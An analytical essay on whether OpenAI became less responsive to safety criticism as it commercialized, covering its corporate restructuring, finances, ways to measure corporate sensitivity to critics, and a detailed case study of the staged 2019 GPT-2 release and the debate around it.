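# Whether OpenAI's sensitivity to safety criticism declined as it commercialized

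## How OpenAI became a commercial company

OpenAI is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco, best known for the chatbot ChatGPT. Its founders set it up in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. By the autumn of 2026 it was taking in about $10 billion a quarter, losing slightly more than that, and had filed papers for a possible public share offering. Over the same years, researchers, employees, users and officials complained that its models, testing or governance exposed people to harm, from bad chatbot advice to the loss of human control over very capable machines. Many of these critics believe that OpenAI listened less as it commercialized, meaning as it came to depend on revenue, outside investors and a corporate form that serves those investors. OpenAI took investors before it had anything to sell, and most of its revenue came years later.

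### From donations to capped profits

In its founding statement, OpenAI (2015) described a laboratory "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" and said its researchers could therefore concentrate on doing good. Sam Altman and Elon Musk were its co-chairs. They and other donors, among them Amazon Web Services and Infosys, committed $1 billion, of which OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny part in the first few years. OpenAI said it would encourage its staff to publish and would share any patents. The founders wrote that nobody could predict when human-level AI might arrive, so it would be important to have a leading laboratory that put a good outcome for everyone above its own interest. In the copy of the statement that Conn (2015) posted the same day in *OpenAI Announced*, for the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with risks from advanced technology, the founders want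 AI distributed as broadly "as is possible safely". The word "safely" no longer appears in that phrase on OpenAI's own page.

Critics hold OpenAI to its 2018 Charter more often than to any other document. In it, OpenAI defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and gave its mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. The company promised to minimize conflicts of interest among employees and stakeholders. Unusually, it also promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any project that shared its values, took safety seriously and came close to building AGI first. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI made this promise because it worried that the late stages of AGI development would become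 a race that left no time for precautions.

Some of what later looked like a retreat was already in the 2018 Charter, in passages that critics quote less often. OpenAI wrote that it expected to need substantial resources, that it had to be at the cutting edge because advocacy alone would not be enough, and that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing in future.

Money was already a problem. Fortune (2019) described the nonprofit as being at a disadvantage to corporate laboratories, many of which did not pay market rates for server time because their parent companies had cloud businesses. Musk, the biggest initial donor, had cut his commitment and left the board early in 2018; OpenAI cited a conflict of interest with his company, Tesla. In March 2019, OpenAI (2019) announced that it would need billions of dollars for computing and staff, and that it had created a "capped-profit"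 company, OpenAI LP, to raise the money.

Under the cap, an investor or employee could earn a return up to a multiple agreed in advance, and anything beyond it went to the nonprofit. The multiple was 100 for the first round of investors. TechCrunch explained at the time that someone who put in $10 million would reach the cap only after the stake had returned $1 billion, and reported that some observers already worried the new company would be no different from any other AI start-up. OpenAI expected lower multiples in later rounds. A forum post, *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, notes that Altman put the figure in "single digits" by 2021. It also cites press reports from 2023 that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, which would double it about every four years. OpenAI had not acknowledged that change.

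OpenAI placed safeguards on the new company, OpenAI LP, which the nonprofit's board controlled. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in it, and only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict. Investors and employees signed agreements that put the company's duty to the Charter first, even if they lost their entire stake. At the time, OpenAI LP had around 100 employees working on capabilities, safety and policy, and it said it was working only on new technology, "not commercial products". It hoped to build safe AGI first and then work out how to produce a return.

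Four months later, Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and became its exclusive cloud provider. In its announcement, OpenAI (2019) said the obvious way to cover costs was to build a product, "but that would mean changing our focus". It said it would instead license some of its technology, with Microsoft as the preferred partner for selling it.

### Products, then a conventional company

OpenAI released its first product in June 2020. It was an application programming interface (API) that let developers send text to GPT-3, the company's largest language model at the time, and get text back, while the model stayed on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI (2020) said it was selling access to help fund its mission and to learn, by watching customers use the system, how to deploy stronger ones safely. The API was also easier to police than a published model. OpenAI had held back the full version of GPT-2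 for months in 2019 for fear of misuse, and could not recall it once it was published. Access to the API began with a private test group, OpenAI reviewed every application before it went live, and it could cut off customers who used the service for harassment or spam. That September, OpenAI also licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's own products (OpenAI, 2020).

OpenAI released ChatGPT for free in November 2022 and gained a mass audience. Four years later, about 100 million people paid for it, according to figures for investors reported in Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. They made up 8.5% of weekly users, which implies nearly 1.2 billion weekly users. In February 2026, the company began showing advertisements in the chatbot (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*). Altman had earlier called advertising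 a "last resort".

OpenAI removed the profit cap on 28 October 2025, when it converted its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. It had first proposed ending the nonprofit's oversight altogether, but dropped that plan after the attorneys general of Delaware and California intervened. Under the final terms, described in OpenAI's *Our structure*, all shareholders hold ordinary stock. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the stock, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors 47%. Fortune (2025) reported that the deal also lifted long-standing limits on raising capital and ended Microsoft's exclusive cloud rights.

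The Foundation's control of the corporation does not depend on how many shares it holds, because it alone appoints and removes the corporation's directors. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), those directors may consider only the mission when they decide on safety and security, and the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model. At the outset, though, every Foundation director except the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, also sat on the corporation's board. The Foundation also has a large financial interest in the business it supervises. In *Built to benefit everyone*, the board's chair, Taylor (2025), presented this as an advantage, writing that the nonprofit will have more money to spend the more OpenAI succeeds, and that its first $25 billion would go to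 health research and to protecting society against AI's risks.

One of the Delaware conditions required the corporation to use the principles of the 2018 Charter to carry out its mission. In April 2026 OpenAI issued a new set of principles. Euronews (2026) compared them with the Charter and found that they omitted the promise to stop competing with a safer project.

On 8 June 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had sent the US securities regulator a draft S-1, the registration document a company needs before it can sell shares to the public (OpenAI, *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC*, 2026). It said that it had not decided on timing and that some things were probably easier to do as a private company. In September, Altman ruled out a listing in 2026 and gave safety work as a reason (Ma, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, 2026).

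### Revenue, losses and valuation

Annualized revenue scales a recent period's sales up to a full year, so for a fast-growing company it is well above the money received. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, gave the figures for 2023 to 2025, which Sherwood News reported in 2026 in *OpenAI’s ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says*. The 2026 figures come from press accounts of what the company told investors. Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter* gives roughly $50 billion for the end of September and mentions another report of $70 billion. The lower figure fits better with the quarter's $10 billion in sales, which is $40 billion a year before accounting for growth.

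OpenAI's best-confirmed recent valuation is from March 2026, when the company announced that it had raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. In November, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) described a further round, but *OpenAI Reportedly Raises US$11 Billion* (The Rio Times, 2026) found no written confirmation from the company.

| Date | Measure | Amount | Basis |
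|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Annualized revenue | $2 billion | OpenAI's finance chief |
| 2024 | Annualized revenue | $6 billion | OpenAI's finance chief |
| 2025 | Annualized revenue | Over $20 billion | OpenAI's finance chief |
| October 2025 | Valuation | About $500 billion | Arithmetic from the Foundation's 26% stake, worth about $130 billion (OpenAI) |
| March 2026 | Valuation | $852 billion | Company announcement (The Rio Times) |
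| End of September 2026 | Annualized revenue | About $50 billion; $70 billion in another report | Unconfirmed press reports (Gulf News) |
| November 2026 | Valuation | $1.25 trillion | Unconfirmed press reports (Deutscher) |

Growth has not made OpenAI self-supporting. Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*, which draws on investor documents seen by The Wall Street Journal, reports that the company's operating loss widened from $10.1 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $10.9 billion in the third. OpenAI therefore needs investors as well as customers, and it is cutting prices to win business from Anthropic.

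### Safety documents, safety teams and critics

A system card is a document in which a developer reports a model's safety tests and known risks, normally on the day of release. It covers the filters and usage rules around the model as well as the model itself. OpenAI writes its own cards and largely chooses what goes into them, though outside testers contribute to some.

The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's policy for measuring dangerous capabilities and deciding what safeguards they require. The company published it in December 2023 and rewrote it in April 2025. The 2025 version covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself, and sets two thresholds for each. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. OpenAI wrote these rules and can amend them, so the Delaware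 condition on the safety committee matters somewhat, because it lets the committee stop a release even when the thresholds would allow it.

Safety teams at companies like OpenAI study how to keep models under control, test them for dangerous behaviour, or design safeguards. They advise, but other people usually decide what the company releases. OpenAI has reorganized its safety teams repeatedly. The best known, the Superalignment team, worked on controlling AI far more capable than people. OpenAI formed it in July 2023 and dissolved it in May 2024.

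OpenAI's critics differ widely in their power to make it act. AI safety researchers at universities and nonprofits worry mostly about catastrophe and can do little beyond publishing. Employees know more than outsiders but may have a duty of confidentiality or own shares in the company. Users complain about harm from the product, and they can leave. Litigants, including Musk and families who blame ChatGPT for a relative's death, can compel OpenAI to answer in court. A regulator may control something the company needs, as Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, did when OpenAI wanted her office not to object to its restructuring. A concession to her is therefore weaker evidence that OpenAI is willing to listen than a concession to a researcher's blog post would be.

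### The charge and OpenAI's answer

The strongest case against OpenAI starts from the company's own premise that freedom from financial obligations helps a laboratory attend to the public good. If that is true, giving up the freedom should make the attention harder to sustain, and OpenAI gave it up in stages. It took on investors under a cap, which it later removed. It also built the product that it had said would change its focus, and later put advertising in ChatGPT. Fortune (2026) compared the mission statements in OpenAI's filings year by year and found a pledge to be unconstrained by financial return in the earliest ones; the current mission statement has no such clause. Critics also doubt the remaining safeguards. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that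 it had ever imposed its values on the business. This argument doesn't assume that anyone at OpenAI stopped caring about safety. Much safety criticism asks for delay, which is far more expensive for a company with competitors to catch and losses to finance than it was for a laboratory living on donations.

OpenAI argues that it has to build advanced AI to help make it safe. In its view, frontier research costs billions that someone must provide, and a laboratory without frontier models has little influence over how others build theirs. OpenAI also considers releasing models part of its safety work, an approach it calls "iterative deployment". In its April 2026 principles, quoted by index.vn, it says society needs to contend with each successive level of AI capability. The reasoning is that gradual release lets people adapt in steps and lets OpenAI discover misuse while the models are still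 weak enough for mistakes to be survivable. In a comment to an American government agency on open models, OpenAI gave the example of GPT-3, which it released through an API so that it could respond to misuse and widen access over time. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, from 2023, it also supported independent audits before new systems are released and public standards for when a developer should stop a training run. OpenAI defends wide distribution on safety grounds too, arguing that a future in which many people hold AI's power is safer than one in which a few do.

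If that is right, holding a model back carries its own safety risk, because the developer learns from its release later, when the next model is stronger. Critics reply that gradual release teaches something only if the developer leaves enough time between steps to learn from each one and is willing to stop when the results are bad. They doubt that a company under OpenAI's financial pressure will do either.

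## What would count as a decline in sensitivity

A company can be careful without listening to anyone, and it can listen to everyone and still be careless. The complaint that OpenAI stopped listening is therefore about its critics' influence, which is a separate matter from how cautious the company was. A measure of that influence is sensitivity: how much more likely OpenAI is to change course when someone criticizes it than it would have been without the criticism. As a formula:

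sensitivity = P(change given criticism) − P(change without it)

P stands for probability, and "change" means a change that answers the complaint. A sensitivity of 0 means that criticism makes no difference, and 1 means that every complaint brings about a change that would not otherwise have happened. A negative value means that criticism makes the change less likely. A laboratory that takes safety seriously could score 0 if it fixed every fault before anyone noticed, while a reckless one could score quite high by fixing only the faults that newspapers reported.

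Nobody can observe how likely OpenAI would have been to act without the criticism. Suppose a researcher complains that OpenAI has released a model without a system card, and OpenAI publishes the card two weeks later. The complaint may have prompted OpenAI to publish it, or the card may already have been awaiting a final check.

Comparing these cases with ones that nobody complained about doesn't solve this, because critics choose their targets. *Taking Aim* (McDonnell, Soule and King, 2017), a study of 300 large firms over fifteen years, argues that activists mostly target the companies that have been most receptive or most resistant in the past, and leave the neutral ones alone. If OpenAI's critics likewise pick the worst releases, or the fights they think they can win, the releases they ignore are a poor guide to what would have happened with the others had nobody complained.

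### An invented example

The figures in this table are made up. They show how far the share of complaints that a company acts on can mislead.

| Period | Complaints | Followed by change | Would have changed anyway | Response rate | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 10 | 6 | 4 | 0.6 | 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 |
| Later | 40 | 16 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 |
| Later, other assumption | 40 | 16 | 12 | 0.4 | 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 |

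In the first two rows, sensitivity rises from 2 changes caused by criticism per 10 complaints in the early period to 3 per 10 in the later one. A critic who kept count of responses would still be sure that the company had stopped listening, because the number of complaints it ignores rises from 4 to 24 and its response rate falls from 60% to 40%.

The last row keeps the observable figures the same and changes only what would have happened without the criticism. Sensitivity now falls by half. Even if criticism never stops a company from making a change it had planned, the response rate is only an upper limit on sensitivity, which could be anywhere from 0 to 0.6 in the early period and from 0 to 0.4 in the later one. Because these ranges overlap, response rates alone cannot show whether sensitivity rose or fell.

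### Estimating what would have happened anyway

Researchers who study many companies can estimate the missing figure by matching each criticized company with a very similar one that escaped criticism. McDonnell and King (2013), in *Keeping up Appearances*, did this for 221 boycotts that activists called against publicly traded companies from 1990 to 2005. They paired each company with an unboycotted one of similar size and reputation that had recently issued about as many press releases on its good works, such as charity or environmental programmes. They then counted these releases in the six months before and after the boycott began.

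The boycotted companies' average rose from 2.4 releases to 3.4. The other companies' average fell from 2.6 to about 2.4, which suggests that the boycotted companies' average would also have fallen a little without a boycott. Adding that expected fall to the boycotted companies' rise, which was 0.95 before rounding, gives an estimated effect of about 1.15 extra releases per company. McDonnell and King also found an increase using a statistical model that accounted for how many other press releases each company issued.

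OpenAI has no closely matched, uncriticized company to compare it with. Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the obvious candidates, but a scandal at one laboratory can also put pressure on the others. Partly for this reason, McDonnell and King did not require their matched pairs to come from the same industry. For a single company, the best substitute is evidence about its plans: a dated internal document, sworn testimony, or an announcement from before the complaint that promised the change. Without such evidence, a change that follows criticism shows only that the criticism may have caused it.

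### What outsiders can observe

A yes-or-no record of whether a company gave in omits much of what is known about a case. McDonnell, King and Soule (2015), in *A Dynamic Process Model of Private Politics*, made this point about boycotts, where such a record groups companies that fight their critics with companies that merely ignore them. They instead studied proposals on social issues that shareholders submit for a company's annual meeting. A company can agree to such a proposal, let shareholders vote on it, or ask the US securities regulator for permission to leave it off the ballot.

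A yearly receptivity score combines these responses. If P is the number of proposals the company accepted, N the number it tried to exclude and V the total, the score is (P² − PN)/V² when P is larger, (PN − N²)/V² when N is larger, and 0 when they are equal. It runs from −1, for a company that tried to exclude every proposal, to 1, for one that accepted them all. A company that accepted three of five proposals, tried to exclude one and let one go to a vote would score (9 − 3)/25, or 0.24. The score is a more finely graded response rate, so on its own it has the same gap as the response rates in the invented example.

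OpenAI's critics rarely use a channel as orderly as a shareholder ballot, but outsiders can usually find out five things about a case.

Latency is the time between a criticism and the first change that addresses it. Latencies are comparable only between similar requests, because a company can withdraw a product update in days, while a new testing programme takes months. A very short latency can also mean the fix was ready before anyone complained.

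Substance is how much of the critic's complaint the change dealt with. None of the press releases that McDonnell and King counted after a boycott mentioned it. The companies instead advertised other good deeds, about 12% more for each additional newspaper article about the boycott. If OpenAI answered a complaint about inadequate testing by announcing a grant programme, that response would count for little.

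Durability is whether the change was still in force later. Measures that companies adopt to defend themselves sometimes last and expand. McDonnell and colleagues followed 300 large American firms from 1993 to 2009 and found that firms activists challenged more often were more likely to start publishing a social responsibility report or to set up a board committee on the subject. They then matched 121 of these adoptions with similar firms that had not made the same change. The adopters became more receptive to later shareholder proposals than the matched firms, and the difference was still there four years later. The adopters' social responsibility ratings did not show a matching improvement, so a company can become easier to influence without behaving better.

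Kellogg Insight's *How Do Activists Create Change?* (2015) describes how a company that must produce a long report hires people who know the subject, some of them former activists, who then become advocates inside the firm. Nike, which had denied responsibility for conditions in its suppliers' factories, adopted a code of conduct in 1999 after campus protests and set up a board committee in 2001. By this reasoning, a safety report or committee that OpenAI created mainly for show could still matter later. But no firm in the 2015 study dropped a report or committee once it had one, whereas OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team within a year of forming it. Any assessment of OpenAI's safety measures therefore has to consider whether each one lasted.

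One measure is what the company gave up in money, time or freedom of action. Another is whether it answered, ignored, hired, threatened or punished the critic. A company can grant a demand and still punish the person who made it, which may discourage others from speaking up. Complaints that people are too afraid to make are never recorded, so a company's response rate can look healthy even when it intimidates critics.

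### Why cost matters

An act reveals more about a company's intentions if an insincere company would lose a lot by copying it. Economists and students of international relations call such acts costly signals. *Decoding Intentions*, by Imbrie, Daniels and Helen Toner, applied the idea to AI. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, published the paper in October 2023. Toner was on OpenAI's board at the time, and Altman objected to what the paper said about the company.

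The three reviewed earlier scholarship and worked through case studies of military AI, of governments' promotion of AI that respects democratic rights, and of companies' releases of language models. They count a statement as a costly signal if the speaker will pay a political, reputational or monetary price for going back on it. CSET lists four ways in which that price can arise:

| Mechanism | When the price falls | Example for AI |
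|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | When the company breaks a public commitment | A promise to test and evaluate models |
| Sunk costs | At the outset | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Later, over time | Continuing verification of AI systems |
| Reducible costs | At the outset, but the company can recover some of it | Investment in models whose workings people can interpret |

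Public promises are the weakest evidence of sensitivity in OpenAI's case, because they bind the company only if somebody punishes it for breaking them. The Charter's offer to stop competing with a safer project looked like an extraordinary constraint for a company to accept, but OpenAI left it out of the 2026 principles with no visible effect on its sales. A delayed product is more convincing evidence, since the company loses revenue whether or not anyone notices the delay.

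Even so, outsiders can find it hard to judge how much a company gives up when it sends a signal. CSET warns that companies may think about costs differently from governments, that not every signal is intentional, and that audiences misread signals when they lack context. A laboratory that pauses a training run may be giving up a lead over its competitors, or it may have needed the computers for other work.

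An expensive decision is also better evidence of caution than of sensitivity to criticism. One of the paper's examples is Anthropic, which held back its chatbot Claude until another company had released a similarly capable product. The delay was expensive, so it is evidence of Anthropic's priorities. It would count as a response to criticism only if critics had asked for it and Anthropic would not have done it otherwise.

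### Five explanations and what each predicts

At least five accounts of OpenAI's behaviour are plausible enough to test.

| Hypothesis | What the record should show |
|---|---|
| Steady decline | For similar complaints, longer latency and weaker, shorter-lived changes as OpenAI's dependence on revenue and investors grew |
| No change, but more criticism to ignore | More ignored complaints in total, but similar treatment of similar complaints throughout |
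| A shift of audience | Slower and smaller responses to safety researchers, with faster and larger ones to users, courts and officials |
| Sensitivity that was never high | Early concessions that were cheap or already planned, and no clear break as the company commercialized |
| Decline followed by recovery | The weakest responses in a middle period, then costlier and more durable ones |

Many critics have a steady decline in mind, and its prediction is the easiest to get wrong because the total number of complaints grew along with OpenAI. Comparing similar complaints from different years helps, but a complaint may still carry less weight when it is one of hundreds. Brayden King, who studies activism against companies at Northwestern University, wondered in Northwestern IPR's *Do Boycotts Work?* (2017) whether the number of boycotts was diluting the effect of each. He said companies might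 do better to "wait it out". If complaints about OpenAI were diluted in the same way, its sensitivity to each one would fall even if nobody there cared less than before.

King's research also gives some reason to expect a shift in which critics OpenAI responds to. *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (King, 2008) examined boycotts reported in national newspapers between 1990 and 2005 and found that companies were more likely to concede when a boycott received a lot of media attention. A technical objection to the way OpenAI tests for biological risks will probably get less coverage than a bereaved family's lawsuit, and for that reason alone may be less likely to change what the company does. Large numbers of users don't necessarily have much influence either. Danye Wang, an accounting researcher, examined store visits and card payments at more than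 500 firms from 2018 to 2020. According to the University of Iowa's *Study finds consumers usually ignore attempts to make retailers behave with more social consciousness*, she found that consumer campaigns rarely succeed and that shareholders, suppliers and regulators may have much more power. Chatbot users may behave differently from shoppers, though, since they can switch to another chatbot in a minute.

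If OpenAI did shift which critics it responded to, an average over all critics would hide the change. Its overall sensitivity could stay level, or even rise, while safety researchers lost nearly all their influence.

If OpenAI's sensitivity to safety criticism was never high, its later record would look as poor as it would after a steady decline. The two explanations differ only about the early years, when complaints were few and OpenAI had little revenue to lose by agreeing. A handful of concessions from that period therefore cannot show that the company was once responsive to criticism. Responsiveness should not be assumed of companies in general, since most companies in studies of boycotts did not concede. McDonnell and colleagues found that 22.4% of the 210 boycotts in their sample ended in a concession, and they put the rate in King's earlier sample at 25%. NewsOne's *Some Boycotts Are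 Effective But Not For the Reason You Think*, which reprints a summary from King's business school, instead reports concessions by 53 of 144 firms, or 37%.

OpenAI's sensitivity to criticism could recover without any change in its attitude toward that criticism. King found that media attention had a stronger effect on companies whose reputations had recently declined, so a run of scandals might make OpenAI easier to influence for a while. In that case, its concessions should weaken again once its reputation improves. More dangerous models could produce a similar pattern without pressure from critics, because alarming test results would give OpenAI reason to be more cautious before anyone complained. That would raise the probability of change without criticism, which is the part of the formula that outsiders cannot see.

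## The GPT-2 release as an early point of comparison

Showing that OpenAI became less sensitive to criticism requires an earlier period for comparison. The obvious choice is the release of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019 and took nine months to publish in full. OpenAI had no products at the time, it explained its reasoning at each step, and its critics wanted opposite things.

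### Four models in nine months

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns, and could often continue a prompt for several coherent paragraphs. OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*, but declined to release the full model because it feared that people would use it to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online or mass-produce spam and abuse. It published a technical paper and a much smaller version, but withheld the training data and training code.

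OpenAI called the decision an experiment and wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It knew other researchers could rebuild the model but thought few would do so at first, which would give the field time to discuss the risks. It promised to discuss the subject publicly again in six months. The post gave no timetable for releasing larger versions.

In May, OpenAI adopted what it called staged release, which meant publishing successively larger versions of a model, with time between them to study misuse. It released the last version on 5 November, according to The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019).

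| Date in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | What OpenAI released with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | Technical paper |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Sample outputs from all four models and a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | 50% | First version of a research report, and a template agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | A stronger detector and an updated report |

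OpenAI also began sharing the two largest versions privately in May, and by August it had four research partners: Cornell University, the University of Oregon, the University of Texas at Austin, and a centre on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies. Their research was meant to inform OpenAI's decision about release, but they had to show the company any manuscript 30 days before submitting it to a publisher. OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds.

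In its August announcement, OpenAI said it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and noted that Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. By November, other developers had released larger language models. OpenAI said in *GPT-2 1.5B release* that it had still followed its staged release plan, to give the field a complete example of the process.

### What OpenAI and its partners found

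In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), most of whom worked at OpenAI, reported what OpenAI and its partners had learned between releases.

In the Cornell study, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain tested whether people would believe news stories written by GPT-2. The model continued a New York Times article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. In an early round, a person picked the best results. Readers found stories from the 355-million-parameter model credible about 66% of the time and those from the two larger models about 75% of the time. The larger models' ratings were statistically similar to those of real Times articles.

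Kreps and McCain then tested stories that nobody had hand-picked, because someone flooding the internet with fake news would probably not hand-pick them either. They showed 200 people per model one story each and asked how believable, accurate and clear it was. On a combined scale from 1 to 10, the average score was 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model and 6.91 for the full model. The difference between the two largest was not statistically significant. No respondent suggested that a machine had written the story, including one who complained that theirs described two nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea.

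OpenAI itself worked on detecting GPT-2's text. On an even mix of GPT-2 and human text, where guessing would be right half the time, its simple detector was right 88% of the time for the smallest model and 74% for the largest. When OpenAI restricted the models to the 40 most likely words at each step, which makes their text more predictable, accuracy rose to 97% and 93%. A stronger detector, built from another language model, reached about 95% on the largest model.

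A detector that is right 95% of the time about both human and machine-written text is still unreliable when machine-written text is rare. If 100 of 10,000 posts on a website were machine-written, it would catch 95 of them but wrongly flag 495 human posts, so about five in six of its flags would be false. OpenAI had written in August that a working system would probably need an accuracy of 99.9% or more.

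To study deliberate misuse, the Middlebury researchers trained GPT-2 further on four collections of extremist writing: white supremacist manifestos, speeches by the leader of Islamic State, anarchist texts, and Marxist-Leninist texts. They then prompted each version to name the greatest danger facing the world. The answers mostly matched the ideology and vocabulary of the training texts. The extra training also made the output much harder for the detector Grover to recognize as machine-written. Grover still rarely mistook human writing for machine text, so even a few "machine" labels among one network's posts would be grounds for suspicion.

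OpenAI also watched online forums for signs of misuse. It found some discussion of misusing the model, which had declined by mid-May, but no sign that anyone had the skill or a serious plan to do it. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that less skilled people posed a less immediate threat than they had thought, but could not rule out misuse by governments or sophisticated criminals.

Not all of these results favoured release. In the August post releasing the 774-million-parameter model, OpenAI wrote that the research on fake news made it generally more cautious. In November, it cited the small difference in credibility between the two largest models as a reason to release the largest. Judging each model against the one before it tends to keep a staged release going, because each new model looks only slightly more dangerous than what is already public. The full model's credibility score was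 0.19 points above its predecessor's but 0.84 above that of the model released in May. OpenAI had said in August that a partner's findings or actual misuse could change its plans, but it named no result that would make it stop.

### Critics on both sides

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, wrote the day after the announcement that academics who worked on language had responded mostly with hostility (*Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, 2019). They saw nothing special in the model and suspected OpenAI was keeping it secret to attract publicity. The Gradient's open letter, *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, accused the company of ending "its love affair with open source".

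Howard was undecided. He estimated that anyone could reproduce GPT-2 for roughly $100,000, which would hardly deter a government planning to disrupt an election. Withholding the model would therefore mainly keep it from small organizations that might use it to build defences. But he thought a delay of a couple of months would give people some warning, and he compared a sudden release to publishing a security flaw before anyone could fix it.

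Vanya Cohen, who built an open copy of GPT-2 as a student at Brown University, said that OpenAI's policy slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought the staged release had achieved little in this case but might set a useful precedent. Oren Etzioni, whose institute had used a similar process for Grover, applauded the intention but questioned the fanfare around the release.

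Others wanted OpenAI to keep withholding the full model. Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, answered the open letter with *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, published in The Gradient. He worried less about spam than about fake public opinion, because a model could write endless varied comments in support of any cause. He suggested giving the model to some nonprofit institutions under contract for specific research, and wanted laws on how companies and governments could use such systems. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, trained his own version of the model and intended to publish it, but changed his mind after talking to other researchers.

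OpenAI's later actions matched several of these requests:

| Request | Made by | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the full model | The open letter, among others | Published it after almost nine months |
| Give researchers access under contract | Zelikman | Began sharing the larger models with partners in May |
| Make tools available for defence | Howard and Cohen | Released sample outputs and a simple detector in May, and a stronger detector in November |
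| Keep the full model private | Zelikman | Kept it private until November |
| Make less fuss | Etzioni and many academics | Made no clear change |

### How much the case can show

The February decision is not evidence that OpenAI was sensitive to public criticism, because OpenAI withheld the model in the same post that announced it, before there had been any. OpenAI had also written in its Charter a year earlier that safety concerns would reduce its publishing. Outside scholars, including Allan Dafoe and Rebecca Crootof, commented privately on drafts of the announcement. Their comments may have affected the decision, but OpenAI did not publish them.

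The change in May is a better candidate for a response to criticism. OpenAI made it about three months after the first complaints, well before the six-month review it had promised, and it addressed much of what critics wanted. But OpenAI gave several reasons for releasing the 355-million-parameter model, including expert opinion and how soon others could build something similar. If other laboratories' progress alone would have persuaded OpenAI to act, the critics made little difference.

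Most of these critics also wanted something different from what safety critics later wanted. The open letter and the academics who complained about secrecy called for OpenAI to be less cautious. OpenAI may have been listening to them when it published more, but that is little evidence of how it would have treated a demand to wait longer. Howard and Cohen were somewhat closer to the later critics, since they argued that openness would help people defend themselves. Zelikman's request for contractual access is the clearest example of a demand for careful handling that OpenAI later met, although nothing shows that OpenAI acted because of him.

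Delaying GPT-2 also put no revenue at risk, because OpenAI had none that depended on it, and if the sceptics were right about the publicity, secrecy may have helped the company. One careful release cannot establish a pattern. The release also overlapped with commercialization. OpenAI set up its capped-profit company a month after the announcement and took Microsoft's $1 billion in July, before it released the two largest models. *OpenAI's flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (2020), in The Next Web, recounts that MIT Technology Review's Karen Hao spent three days at the company's office and reported in February 2020 that its public ideals did not match its behaviour in private.

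### The argument over GPT-2 in 2025

Six years later, OpenAI and its former head of policy research, Miles Brundage, disagreed about what the episode had meant. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI said it used to expect AGI to arrive as a sudden leap, so the only way to prepare was to practise by treating existing systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". It gave its initial refusal to release GPT-2 as an example. It said it now expected gradual progress, and that the way to make the next system safe was to learn from how people use the current one.

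Brundage, who had worked on the 2019 release and had since left the company, called this rewriting history. *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports that he praised most of OpenAI's post but said that no part of the GPT-2 decision was based on a belief in sudden leaps. OpenAI had released the model in increments and shared what it learned at each one, which he considered fully consistent with its current approach. He feared that the new account would make safety concerns look alarmist, and that people would then need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger to get the company to do anything except "keep shipping". OpenAI did not respond to Nolan's request for comment.

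The documents from 2019 mostly support Brundage. OpenAI's announcement listed ordinary abuses, such as fake news and phishing, and did not mention AGI arriving suddenly. Solaiman and colleagues explained that OpenAI used findings from the smaller models to decide what to do with the larger ones, which is very close to learning from deployment.

Some evidence also supports OpenAI's version. Jack Clark, then its policy director, told MIT Technology Review in 2019 that a field trying to build AGI would need past examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one. The GPT-2 release was therefore practice for later systems, although such practice would be just as useful if progress were gradual. The February announcement also did not promise the later stages that Brundage emphasized. By November 2019, OpenAI had evidence from its own monitoring that it had overestimated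 the immediate threat from less skilled users.

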